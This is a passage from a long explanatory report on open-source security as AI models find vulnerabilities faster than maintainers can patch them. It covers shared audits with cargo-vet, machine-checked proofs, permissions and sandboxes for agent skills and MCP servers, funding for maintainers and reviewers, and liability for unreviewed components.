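Most of these rules date from before the spring of 2026, when curl's reports improved. Rules that keep out reports of invented flaws do not reduce the number of valid reports that maintainers must review. Requiring a working reproducer helps with both kinds of report, because it exposes false claims quickly and gives the maintainer a test for the eventual fix.

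### Whether repair keeps pace

Anthropic publishes running totals of the vulnerabilities its models have found in open-source software. By 22 May 2026, its Claude Mythos Preview model had produced 23,019 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726, or 91%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Nobody outside Anthropic had checked the other 21,119.

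The models were less reliable about severity. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports on 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. Reviewers agreed that 1,587 were real but rated only 1,094 of them high or critical.

A message on Openwall's security mailing list preserved the totals for confirmed reports in May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them:

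| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 vulnerabilities a day and learned of about three patches a day. The number without a known patch roughly tripled.

Some gap is normal because patches come later than reports, but repair was clearly not keeping pace with discovery. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 vulnerabilities reported by 22 May, 967 of those vulnerabilities (61%) would have had no known patch more than five months later.

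The unpatched total probably overstates the danger. Maintainers may fix a flaw without telling Anthropic, or decide that it isn't worth fixing. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, findings that maintainers decline to fix still count as true positives. curl's experience also suggests that maintainers may consider some of the vulnerabilities a scanner reports to be ordinary bugs. However, the patched total includes fixes that many users have not installed, as happened with Log4j.

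Anthropic's findings wait first for people to check them and then for maintainers to repair the flaws. Anthropic describes human checking as the slowest step before it can report a finding, and this delay currently protects maintainers from thousands more reports. In comments quoted by SecurityWeek, Anthropic acknowledged in May that its reports were adding to an "already-overloaded security ecosystem". If it hired more people to check findings, some of the backlog would shift from Anthropic to maintainers.

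Sending a tested patch with each report would help more, because it reduces the repair work. Daniel Stenberg encourages this on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, even when the patch is imperfect, since a maintainer can improve it. But someone who knows the project still has to check that the patch fixes the cause of the bug and breaks nothing else. Machine-checked proofs could replace part of that check where someone has defined exactly what the code must do.

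### A surge or a lasting rise

AI may be clearing a backlog of flaws that people overlooked for decades, in which case reports will become less frequent as maintainers fix those flaws. The extra work may instead continue, because developers keep writing new code and the models keep getting better at finding mistakes in it.

A simple example shows how both could be true. Suppose a project has 200 undiscovered flaws, AI tools find a tenth of the remaining ones each month, and new code adds two a month. The tools find 20 flaws in the first month and about seven a month a year later. Eventually they find two a month, as many as new code adds. If a better AI model can detect 200 flaws that earlier ones could not, another surge begins.

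Some of curl's experience suggests that the surge in AI bug reports is temporary. In the months before May 2026, several AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes. Mythos Preview then examined the code and reported five vulnerabilities, but the team confirmed only one, which was low severity. Stenberg wrote at the time that finding new bugs was slowly getting harder.

But according to the Mythos report, the search also found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in how a program uses the computer's memory. In September, Anthropic's scanner found one, the serious flaw that brought the October release forward, though an attacker could have exploited it only under several unlikely conditions. Unless the flaw was introduced after the earlier search, that search missed it, so a scan that finds little is weak evidence that a project is nearly free of flaws.

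By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, well above the minimum of about 60 implied by Stenberg's May projection. Each published fix prompts researchers to use AI to look for similar mistakes nearby. Stenberg expected no decline for several months.

The age of newly found flaws would be a better guide to maintainers' future workload than their number. If most are many years old, the tools are probably working through a backlog that will shrink, but if a growing share come from recent code, maintainers should expect the work to continue. Researchers could measure this using curl's advisories, which record the versions each flaw affects.

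MCP servers have a smaller backlog of old flaws to clear, because the protocol has existed only since November 2024, and publishers are still adding hundreds of servers a day. For agent tools, a lasting rise in bug reports therefore seems more likely than a temporary surge. Their maintainers are also less prepared for it than curl's, since most publishers are small.

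## Shared audits, proofs and limits on what tools can do

Different companies often review the same code because their software depends on the same packages. If they shared their results, each package would need fewer reviews. Some reviews may also be unnecessary if a computer can check a proof about the code or if a tool runs where it can't reach anything valuable.

### Pooling audits with cargo-vet

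In June 2022 the Firefox browser depended on almost 400 outside packages written in the language Rust. Holley (2022), in *Securing our Rust supply chain with cargo-vet*, told its developers that they had lacked an efficient way to audit this code. The browser's maker, Mozilla, had therefore worked with other companies on cargo-vet, a tool that compares a project's Rust packages with a list of recorded audits. Mozilla's *Cargo Vet* describes how it works:

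1. A developer reads one version of a package and records who read it, which version it was and what standard it met. The record sits in a file in the project's own repository.
2. Other projects that trust this organisation import its file.
3. When somebody adds or updates a package, cargo-vet looks for a matching audit and blocks the change if it finds none.
4. If an audit exists for a different version, the developer reads only the lines that differ. In the documentation's sample output, importing Mozilla's audits shrinks one review from 2,033 lines to 17.

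Suppose ten companies use the same 200 packages. If each company reviews everything itself, they do 2,000 reviews in total. If they pool the work, they need only 200, or 20 per company. The saving depends on how many packages they share. If all ten share only 100 packages and each also uses 100 that none of the others use, they need 1,100 reviews, and the saving drops from 90% to 45%.

Mozilla reports that Firefox used 406 Rust packages, the Rust compiler 357, and wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs, 310. The three projects had 107 packages in common, and each shared about half its packages with at least one of the others. Reviewing each project separately would take 1,073 package reviews, but the overlap implies roughly 750 different packages, so sharing reviews would have reduced the number by about 30%. Adding more projects would avoid more duplicate reviews of common packages, but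 would not reduce the reviews needed for packages that only one project uses.

The drawback of pooling is that fewer people read each package. If every reviewer has an even chance of noticing a flaw, ten independent reviews would almost certainly find it, provided that whoever noticed it told the others. One pooled review would miss it half the time, leaving it in all ten companies' products. If the companies asked for two reviews of each package, they would find up to 75% of such flaws with 400 reviews, still a fifth of the original work.

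### Coverage and trust in the auditor

A project can start using cargo-vet in about five minutes because the tool puts every package already in use on a list of exemptions. The check then passes even if nobody has audited anything, so the number of passing projects is a poor measure of how much code people have read.

There seems to be no published figure for the share of Rust packages with an audit. Large companies had not finished their audits. Google's *Open sourcing our Rust crate audits* (2023) refers to a "collective audit backlog", and ChromeOS's *cargo-vet*, a guide for developers of Google's laptop operating system, also describes a backlog. A researcher could measure coverage project by project, because open-source projects publish their lists of exemptions with their code.

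The audits themselves are harder to judge. Mozilla says in its documentation that when somebody submits one, "there is no real way to check their work". It advises projects to accept audits only from people whom they would allow to approve a stranger's patch alone, a standard Jia Tan would have met at xz-utils by 2023.

Projects can also declare that they trust everything a particular account publishes for a limited period. This saves a lot of reading for packages that change every week. But if an attacker stole the account, cargo-vet would let a malicious release through.

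*Cargo Sherlock* (Hassnain, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool meant to make such assumptions visible. The tool gives each assumption a cost and looks for the set with the lowest total cost that implies a package is safe. In the paper's example, Alice wrote a package that depends on one by Bob. Trusting Alice costs 20, trusting Bob costs 5, and two rules that connect their trustworthiness to the safety of their code cost 10 each, so the total is 45. An argument from the package's many downloads would cost 50. If the user hears something bad about Alice and raises the cost of trusting her to 30, the first total becomes 55 and the tool switches to the argument from downloads. This is an improvement because the user can see what they are relying on, but the costs are still judgements. Many downloads also don't guarantee safety, since litellm had a great many when attackers took it over.

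Auditors who read only the differences between versions can miss dangers that depend on the existing code. The 2013 patch that led to Log4Shell looked reasonable in isolation, but it was dangerous because of how Log4j already treated the text it logged. Mozilla warns auditors that they may also have to read part of the older version.

Mozilla also expects Rust to be easier to audit than most languages, because it prevents most memory errors by default. That is less true where Rust code calls libraries written in C. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) reports 269 confirmed findings from AI-run audits of this kind of code in 19 packages and the Linux kernel. Of these, 213 were undefined behaviour, meaning that Rust no longer guarantees what the program will do. Programmers could trigger 191 of the 213 without using any feature that Rust marks as unsafe, so auditors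 could miss such bugs if they skipped packages that looked like ordinary Rust.

Few people volunteer to read an obscure package, but cargo-vet by default blocks any package that has no audit. A malicious package with a name like a popular one therefore stays blocked until a developer reads it or deliberately exempts it.

Developers could apply the same method to locally run MCP servers and to skills, which have fixed files that an audit can refer to. But among the skills that Pandey and colleagues examined, 2,830 of the 2,871 that declared a dependency left at least one unpinned. An audit of such a skill would not cover everything it runs. Users of a remote server have no version to match against an audit.

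### Curated distributions

Users of a Linux distribution such as Debian go further and let one organisation choose and prepare nearly all their software. Debian's volunteers package each program and hold new versions in a testing area. They publish a stable release about every two years, and between releases they mostly add security fixes to the older versions. Debian offers tens of thousands of packages, while npm has more than three million, so most npm packages have never been through this kind of selection.

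The xz attack is mixed evidence for curation. Debian's packagers accepted the backdoored releases, and the wait before a stable release protected most users more than the packagers' review did.

A two-year cycle would be too slow for agent tools. The Model Context Protocol is only two years old, so a distribution that fixed its contents in November 2024 would contain almost no MCP servers today. A directory could instead offer a small selection that changes once a month, which would work like a long cooldown. Its staff would have to prepare urgent fixes separately, as Debian's volunteers do.

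### Proofs that anyone can recheck

An audit's quality depends on the auditor, and another person can't confirm the findings without reading the code again. A machine-checked proof avoids this problem. Somebody writes a *specification*, an exact mathematical statement of what a program must or must not do. A person or an AI model then writes a proof that the program meets it, and a small program called a proof checker tests every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models suit this work because the checker rejects a faulty proof and the model tries again, so its mistakes do no harm. Anyone can rerun the checker later without needing to know or trust the proof's author.

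Formally verifying software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

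The project started from fuzz tests the libraries already had as part of OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service. These tests can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. An eight-byte input has about 18 quintillion possible values, and trying them all at a million a second would take over 580,000 years.

Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into specifications. Under each specification, the compiled program must finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. Claude also found and patched bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years.

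### What the proofs leave out

A library can meet that specification and still be dangerous. postmark-mcp copied its users' emails without crashing, and Log4Shell exploited a feature that worked as its programmers intended. Such proofs address one large class of accidental flaws but do almost nothing against malicious releases.

A specification for an email tool could require that each message go only to the recipients the user named. Someone would have to write that specification, and a reviewer would have to judge whether it ruled out the right things. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that this work becomes the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. Proofs could still save reviewers a lot of reading. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts Anthropic's project at a billion lines of Rocq, which no person could review, but people need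 to read only the specifications and the description of the computer on which the programs run.

In Anthropic's case, that description covers only programs that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a RISC-V processor. Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to describe mathematically. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers an x86 program running on Linux from start to finish, so the limit to RISC-V may not last long.

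Some proofs are about a copy of the program. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents rewrite parts of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, in the proof language Lean. The agents compared each copy with the original on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. If the two differ on an untested input, a proof about the copy could still be wrong about CPython itself. So far the copies cover 16% of CPython. The project also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that could let ordinary Python code crash CPython or corrupt its memory. Many MCP servers are written in Python, so their users would benefit from fixes, but CPython's maintainers first have to make them.

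Proof software can have bugs too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) uses a mistake in how Lean handles text to make it display a nonsensical proof as correct. The mistake was outside Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, and Lean's developers have fixed it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that testing a proven version of the compression library zlib revealed a memory error in the software that Lean programs need to run. These bugs are a reason to keep testing proven programs, though a single fix to shared software like this protects everyone who uses it.

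A proof also applies to one exact version. If Claude had to patch a library before proving it safe, users benefit only once the maintainers accept the patch and publish a release. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three reasons why verified software is rare: missing tools, cost and lack of adoption. AI has reduced the cost far more than it has helped with adoption.

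### What skills declare

Users can also limit the harm a tool could do without first checking whether it is safe. On a phone, for example, an app must ask for access to the camera, and the operating system blocks it if the user refuses. Agent skills have a similar-looking field, but it works in almost the opposite way.

An author can use this field to list the tools that a skill uses. The agent then runs those tools without asking the user first, but the agent doesn't block tools that the author left out. The field also has no way to specify access to passwords or keys.

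Pandey and colleagues compared these lists with what each skill's files suggest it can do. Besides the half that showed evidence of running commands, 35% could read files, 31% could write them, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could use stored credentials. Of the 6,061 skills whose header their software could read, only 770 declared any tools. Of those:

- 59% left out something that the skill can do,
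- 39% listed something that it doesn't appear to need,
- 22% matched.

Some skills made both kinds of mistake, so the first two figures overlap. Listing too many tools is the more dangerous mistake because it removes prompts for tools the skill doesn't need. Leaving a tool out misleads a reviewer, but the agent still asks the user for permission.

Earlier studies of phone apps and browser extensions found that developers mostly asked for too much access. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference between these and agent skills to enforcement. An app can't use access it hasn't requested, but a skill can use whatever the agent can reach, so its author has little reason to list all the access it needs.

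Their scanner inferred these capabilities from the files. When they ran the skills, only about one in twelve used the command line. A single run leaves much of a skill unused, so the true share is probably between one in twelve and one in two. The finding that few authors declare anything doesn't depend on the scanner's results.

### Sandboxes

The operating system or the program that runs the agent has to enforce the limits on a tool. A sandbox can restrict a tool to certain files and internet addresses, whatever the tool tries to do. If FutureSearch's engineer had run his MCP server in a sandbox that hid his passwords and allowed connections only to FutureSearch, the malicious litellm release could still have frozen his laptop, but it could not have sent his keys to the attackers. Log4Shell attacks usually required the victim's machine to contact the attacker's server, and a similar restriction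 would have blocked that connection. Jia Tan disabled a restriction of this kind in xz, which suggests that such restrictions hinder attackers.

A sandbox is much less useful when the harmful act resembles what the tool is supposed to do. The postmark-mcp tool needed access to email, so no reasonable limit on files or network addresses would have revealed a hidden recipient.

Skills are also harder to confine than MCP servers. A local MCP server is a separate program, so the operating system can restrict it separately. But once an agent has read a skill's instructions, nothing reliably shows whether a later command came from the skill or from the user's request. Limits therefore have to apply to the whole session, including any other tools the agent is using.

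### Broad access and habitual approval

Many people want agents because agents can do a lot. A coding agent is of little use unless it can run commands, and those commands can also read files and contact servers. Pandey and colleagues found that more popular skills tended to carry more risk, which suggests that users choose tools with broad access. Asking the user to approve each action doesn't solve this, because people get used to warnings and click through them, and an agent may ask dozens of times in an afternoon.

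Narrow limits can still help if they are the default. Pandey and colleagues gave each skill an exposure score, based on what it can reach and how independently it acts. Nearly half scored zero, and these were mostly written guidance such as style guides. An agent that loads only such skills could start without network access or a command line, and its user would see a prompt only when a task needed more access. People are more likely to read these prompts if they are rare.

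Reviewers could then concentrate on the skills that need more access. The table shows how long they would take to read different groups of the 6,309 skills, at ten minutes per skill.

| Skills to read | Number | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,309 | 1,052 |
| High or critical exposure | 1,621 | 270 |
| Can reach private data, untrusted content and an outside server | 628 | 105 |
| Can use credentials and the network | 397 | 66 |

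All 206 skills that the scanner classified as malicious were in the high or critical group, so reviewers could have examined them all in about a quarter of the time. This result is partly circular because the same scanner produced both ratings. An attacker who fooled it about a skill's purpose might also fool it about the skill's reach. Enforced limits would reduce that danger. An agent without network access can't send passwords to an attacker, even if the scanner wrongly rated a skill harmless.

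The same approach would reduce the number of reviewers needed for new skills. If 10% of the roughly 1,940 skills arriving each day on one marketplace fell into the 628-skill category, five or six reviewers could read those, whereas reading every new skill would take 54. Pandey and colleagues suggest that an independent assessor could publish a signed list of what each version of a skill can do, much as cargo-vet users publish audits. They have not built such a system or tested whether it would help users decide.

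Programmers would gain least from narrow defaults, since they want their agents to run commands all day. They could instead give the agent a separate environment that contains only the project, with keys that work only for that project and soon expire. A malicious skill could still damage the project's code, but there would be few passwords for it to steal.

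## Paying for maintenance and review

Pooled audits and narrow permissions leave less code to check, but people still have to check the rest. Many of them are volunteers, although the companies that depend on their work could easily afford to pay them.

### Why users wait for one another

Suppose 5,000 companies use the same package. A thorough audit costs $10,000 and would save each company an average of $20 in expected losses. The total saving is $100,000, ten times the cost, but no company will spend $10,000 to save $20. If they split the bill, each would pay $2, but each would still do best to let the others pay, because it gets the safer package either way. Economists call this the *free-rider problem*.

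Domenech Burin (2026), in *Measuring the Invisible*, notes that studies compare open-source software to shared grazing land, which farmers ruin when each uses too much of it. The comparison fits maintainers' time better than the code, because people can copy a package without using it up, but each question they send takes some of a maintainer's time.

The problem is smaller when one user has a lot at stake. A company that expects the audit to save it $15,000 will pay the whole bill, and the other 4,999 users benefit for free. Companies also pay more readily when their own customers benefit. In May 2026, IBM and Red Hat launched Project Lightwell to deal with risky open-source packages that Red Hat's customers use. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, puts its funding at $5 billion. That is roughly 700 times the annual budget of Alpha-Omega,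 a Linux Foundation fund that pays for security work in shared projects, though the $5 billion may cover many years.

*The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by the economists Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, uses data on the open-source code in companies' products and websites to estimate what it would cost to replace. Rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company had to write its own versions, the total would be $8.8 trillion, according to The Decoder. The second estimate is larger because it counts the same code again for each company that uses it. The blog irvingwb (2024) gives its range as $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

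Neither figure is the cost of review. Reading a package takes the same time whether ten companies use it or ten thousand, and the work depends on how much code there is and how often it changes. But the study does suggest that users could afford to pay. About 3,000 programmers account for 96% of the $8.8 trillion. Paying 3,000 people $200,000 a year would cost $600 million, less than 0.02% of what the world spent on software in 2020. (Some of those programmers have probably moved on, so they may not be the right 3,000 people to pay.)

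### Maintainers' pay and reasons for quitting

The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body that funds open-source maintenance, surveyed more than 500 maintainers. A third were not paid for the work, according to Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025).

Tidelift, a company that collected money from businesses and paid maintainers, reported in 2023 that 22% of the maintainers it surveyed had quit maintaining a project and another 36% had considered it. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports that 54% cited other priorities in life and work as a reason, 51% loss of interest and 44% burnout. Fewer cited low pay (38%, up from 32% in the previous survey). Tidelift's 2024 survey again found that more than half had quit or considered quitting.

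Paying maintainers could help with the first reason as well as the last, since a maintainer with a salary may not need another job. Pay is less likely to revive lost interest.

Both organisations had a stake in the answers, because both exist to pay maintainers. No complete list of maintainers exists from which to draw a random sample, so the percentages describe the people who chose to reply. Exhausted maintainers may have been too busy to reply, or they may have been especially keen to do so.

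### What the main funders bought

Alpha-Omega gave out nearly $4.5 million in 2024, when its donors were Amazon's cloud division, Google and Microsoft. According to Alpha-Omega's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the money helped staff security teams at ten organisations and paid for audits of software such as OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. One of its grantees, the Rust Foundation, introduced trusted publishing on the Rust registry in 2025, according to Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report 2025 Q3* (2025). Alpha-Omega now has an annual budget of over $7 million, and its backers include Anthropic and OpenAI.

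AI companies became major donors in March 2026. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and four other donors, to be managed by Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation. Some of these companies sell models that now find many bugs, so they are partly paying for work that their own products create.

In May, Alpha-Omega began placing security engineers in open-source organisations to check bug reports and help write fixes. There are now 26 engineers in 11 communities, including Rust, Node.js and the Linux kernel. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* projects that they will validate, triage or fix about 7,300 findings in six months, or 11 per engineer per week. The projection is based on short surveys of the engineers, and it counts a triaged report the same as a fixed flaw.

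The Sovereign Tech Agency signs contracts for specific work, which start at €50,000 and last six months to two years. The curl project used one to work through 122 known bugs and support newer versions of the web's HTTP protocol. *KDE Receives Over €1M from Sovereign Tech Fund for Software Development* (Nestor, 2026) gives a total of over €24.6 million for more than 60 projects. Domenech Burin counts 187 projects, so the €24.6 million figure may also be out of date. OpenForum Europe's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Public Support Letter* (2026) calls for a similar fund for the whole EU, with at least €350 million over seven years.

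GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund makes smaller grants to more projects. Each project receives $10,000, with $6,000 paid during a three-week training course and the rest at check-ins after six and twelve months. The first three sessions covered 138 projects, according to GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026), and a fourth added 50 in 2026. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, $10,000 pays for about 11 working days. The training and access to GitHub's security staff may well be worth more to a project than the money.

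### PyPI's two security posts

Alpha-Omega pays for two security jobs at the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI. Mike Fiedler is PyPI's Safety & Security Engineer, and Seth Larson is the foundation's Security Developer-in-Residence. *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person* (Hopper, 2026) reported in May that Fiedler was still PyPI's only full-time safety employee.

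Assuming each job costs $200,000 a year, the two together cost about $1.20 for every new project that PyPI receives. That money paid for quarantine, among other things. PyPI added quarantine during the first year of Fiedler's post and had used it on around 140 projects by May. In March, an automatic version cut off the malicious telnyx release. Most funders cannot show such a clear link between a grant and a security result.

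The arrangement is also fragile because one funder supports both jobs. Round-the-clock cover needs at least five people and would cost $1 million a year at the same assumed rate, or about $3 per new project.

### Paying for reviewers as well as findings

A grant that pays for writing fixes but not for reviewing them can lengthen the review queue. Suppose a project's volunteers can review four security fixes a week and a newly funded engineer writes ten. The queue then grows by six fixes a week, and paying a second engineer to write fixes would not increase the number that reach users.

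The Drupal project, which makes software for running websites, planned its Alpha-Omega grant around this problem. In *Introducing the Drupal AI Security Initiative*, the Drupal Association's account of the first six weeks, Farriss explains that engineers there can't approve their own fixes.

The association thought one full-time engineer would probably produce findings faster than volunteers could review them, so it split the grant between one person who writes fixes, two who review them, and others who look after infrastructure and coordination. Both reviewers were already on Drupal's volunteer security team, and the grant partly pays for time they used to give for free.

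In those six weeks the team resolved ten security issues, two more than it had promised for the whole six months. The association now sees review capacity as the emerging constraint, according to The DropTimes' *Drupal Association Reports First Six Weeks of AI Security Initiative*.

Bug bounties instead pay outsiders for findings. The German fund commissioned a study that warned careless bounty programmes may do more harm than good, according to Linux Foundation Europe's *Facilitating Open Source Maintenance*. curl's experience before it ended its bounty in January supports the warning.

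### Whether funding changed outcomes

Funders mostly report activity, such as how many projects they helped. GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* also reports that projects in the first two sessions of its fund fixed over 1,100 vulnerabilities detected by GitHub's scanner. That is about 15 per project, but it doesn't show how many an attacker could have exploited, or how many the maintainers would have fixed without the fund.

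The Atlantic Council's *O$$ security* used an automated score from zero to ten to compare the security practices of funded and unfunded projects among the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI and on npm. Funded projects scored moderately better, and those with several sources of money tended to do better still. But the data came from a single point in time, so the difference may arise because well-run projects are better at attracting money. The programming language Gleam may be an example. It went through GitHub's programme in 2026 and no vulnerabilities turned up. EEF (2026), the foundation that supports the Erlang and Elixir languages, credits this to Gleam's earlier security work.

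Domenech Burin, a data scientist at the Sovereign Tech Agency, tried to estimate the effect of funding on project activity. The study covers four projects that the agency funded early: PyPI, curl, RubyGems and the tools for the Fortran language. It compares them with a combination of unfunded projects, chosen so that its activity closely matched theirs before the funding began. Any later difference in activity is an estimate of the funding's effect.

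The funded projects made more code changes, and they received and accepted more proposed changes. They also received more new issues, which include bug reports. The study found no significant effect on the number of releases, contributors or closed issues. Domenech Burin concludes that the funding led existing developers to do more work but did not bring in new developers or clear the backlog faster.

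With only four projects, the study could easily miss a modest effect. For instance, curl's contract paid for resolving known bugs, and an increase in bugs resolved could disappear when averaged with results from very different projects. The study also didn't measure security outcomes, and a project can make many more changes without becoming safer.

Drupal's results are closer to a measure of outcomes. According to Alpha-Omega, Drupal issued 256 security advisories in the five months to the end of October 2026, more than in the previous two and a half years. The monthly rate therefore rose at least sixfold. The funded team helped the volunteers keep up, but AI tools were finding more flaws at the same time, and nobody knows how many advisories the volunteers would have issued alone.

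Researchers could fairly easily compare how quickly patches appeared in the 11 communities that received Alpha-Omega's engineers and in similar ones that didn't. Anthropic records how many of the vulnerabilities it reports have a known patch, and the engineers started work in the same month as Anthropic's first published totals.

### The price of a review

Suppose again that a full-time reviewer costs $200,000 a year, including benefits and equipment, and spends six hours a day on reviews for 220 days. That gives 1,320 hours of review a year at about $152 an hour, so a ten-minute review costs about $25. The table applies these costs to the arrival rates given earlier.

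| New items | Per day | Yearly cost at ten minutes | Yearly cost at one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry servers | 740 | $6.8 million | $41 million |
| PyPI projects | 900 | $8.3 million | $50 million |
| MCP Registry versions | 1,700–2,500 | $16–23 million | $94–138 million |
| Skills on one marketplace | 1,940 | $18 million | $107 million |

The AI companies' $12.5 million would therefore pay for a ten-minute look at every new MCP server for nearly two years, or an hour-long review of each for less than four months, if the rate of new arrivals stopped growing.

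A registry could instead charge publishers $25 for each new server. The income would rise with the number of submissions, and the fee would discourage bulk attacks. The campaign that used at least 1,184 malicious skills would have cost its organisers about $30,000 in fees. But $25 would hardly deter an attacker with one carefully prepared tool, and an attacker who had stolen a publisher's account could avoid the fee by updating an existing server. Charging for every update would make that second attacker pay, but it would also make honest maintainers pay to release security fixes. Some hobbyists would stop publishing or move to a directory without a fee.

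A levy on directory operators avoids these problems for publishers. If the operators had ten million users between them, $6.8 million a year would come to 68 cents per user. Each operator would pay according to its number of users, and all could use the reviews. Getting operators to join would be difficult, because one that stays out could still read the published reviews. Unless a law requires payment, the largest operators would have to decide that the reviews are worth paying for even if others benefit for free.

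### Neglected packages and trusted people

Critics of funding programmes object that money goes to well-known projects. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) tests how well support matches need on PyPI. It models how a change in one package's maintenance would affect everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In the model, about 80% of the total effect came from 0.1% of packages, or roughly 720. Existing programmes varied a great deal in how well the packages they support matched this group.

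Download counts would be a poor substitute for such a model, because they were only weakly to moderately related to a package's importance in the dependency network. But the model measures maintenance by recent activity, which can be misleading. A small, finished package that needs few changes looks neglected, and xz-utils under Jia Tan would have looked healthy.

Still, 720 packages is a manageable number. Having someone spend one day a week on each would take 144 full-time people and cost about $29 million a year. That is four times Alpha-Omega's budget but well below the €50 million a year proposed for Europe.

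Some of these packages may have no maintainer to pay. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a joint effort by companies including Amazon, Anthropic and Google. Akrites promises to act as maintainer of last resort for critical packages that have no active maintainer. Its engineers would be able to publish fixes, so users would have to trust them as much as they trust a maintainer.

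It takes longer to build trust in people than to hire them. xz-utils needed a successor whom Lasse Collin had reason to trust, and a grant in 2022 could not have produced one within weeks. It might have paid for more of Collin's own time, if he had wanted that. Alpha-Omega's 26 engineers show that money can bring in skilled people within months for jobs such as checking reports, where a maintainer still decides what to accept. Drupal pays people the community already trusts, which is faster still but works only until those people have no more hours available.

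Short grants are poorly suited to funding review, because a reviewer may need six months to learn a large project. Alpha-Omega's placements began with six months of funding and have been renewed once. Farriss asks for a lasting source of money that the community controls.

Other volunteers don't want a job. Domenech Burin describes a culture that has historically discouraged talk of payment. Paid work also brings deadlines to something people do for pleasure. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (2024) cites research on Rust in which some volunteers thought paid developers lacked personal attachment to the project. Maintainers interviewed for *Sustaining Maintenance Labor for Healthy Open Source Software Projects through Human Infrastructure* (2024) said donations from individuals were usually too small to sustain a project, but most valued them as recognition. A funder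 can also help a maintainer who refuses a salary by paying somebody else to sort bug reports or automate releases.

### Agent tools made by individuals

Some of this money already reaches agent tools. GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security in the AI era* reports that the 50 projects in the latest session of GitHub's fund included OpenClaw and n8n-MCP. OpenClaw finished the session with an incident response plan and an audit of its automated build processes. GitHub invited it because it was the fastest-growing project on the site, a sensible criterion but one that few individuals' tools will ever meet.

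Smaller grants reach projects further down the list. *OSS Grants* (2025), from software executive Guillermo Rauch's account, rauchg, lists 35 grants of $1,000 each, including one for a tool that helps agents work with databases. At the assumed rate, $1,000 pays for about six and a half hours of review.

Grants to individual authors can't cover everyone. In late August, 14,063 publishers had a single server in the MCP Registry, and giving each of them $10,000 would cost about $141 million. Many of their tools have few users, and some don't even start, so most of that money would do little to improve safety. Paying reviewers at the directories would cost far less and impose no obligations on hobbyists.

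The companies whose agents use these tools are the most likely to pay for maintenance and review. They gain when more tools work safely with their products, and there are few enough of them to agree on how to split the cost. They already pool money for PyPI's security staff through Alpha-Omega. But a company that reviews tools for its own directory may prefer to keep the results to itself as a selling point, in which case its competitors will pay to review the same code again.

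## Legal duties and liability for unreviewed components

Voluntary funding depends on companies choosing to pay for work that also helps their competitors. Lawmakers can instead make a party liable for the harm an unreviewed component causes, and let it decide how much review is worth paying for.

### Who can prevent harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

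Suppose 1,000 businesses use the same free MCP server, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of losing $500,000 through a flaw in it. A ten-hour audit costs about $1,520 at the rate assumed earlier and would halve the risk. If each business bears its own losses, an audit saves it $250 a year, so none buys one. If one party has to cover the losses of all 1,000, the same audit saves it $250,000 a year.

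A volunteer author understands the code best but probably couldn't pay for the damage. An author with $20,000 in savings loses the same $20,000 whether the damage is $50,000 or $5 million, so liability gives them little reason to pay for more review and a strong reason to stop publishing. A registry or directory can review a tool once for all its users. An agent company that runs a directory can do the same, and it also decides what tools can access by default. The business that deploys the agent would have to repeat a review that others may have already done. But only the business knows which of its data is sensitive, and it can give the agent access to one table instead of the whole database.

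Who can prevent harm most cheaply depends on the precaution. Review costs least when directories and agent companies do it, while businesses can limit access more cheaply than anyone else. If directories had to pay for all losses, businesses would have less reason to limit access.

Making directories liable would also hurt small tools. In the example, an audit pays for itself once a tool has seven business users. If a tool has only three, a liable directory would do better to drop it. The directory might also drop popular free tools, since an audit would still leave half the risk and the directory may earn nothing from listing them.

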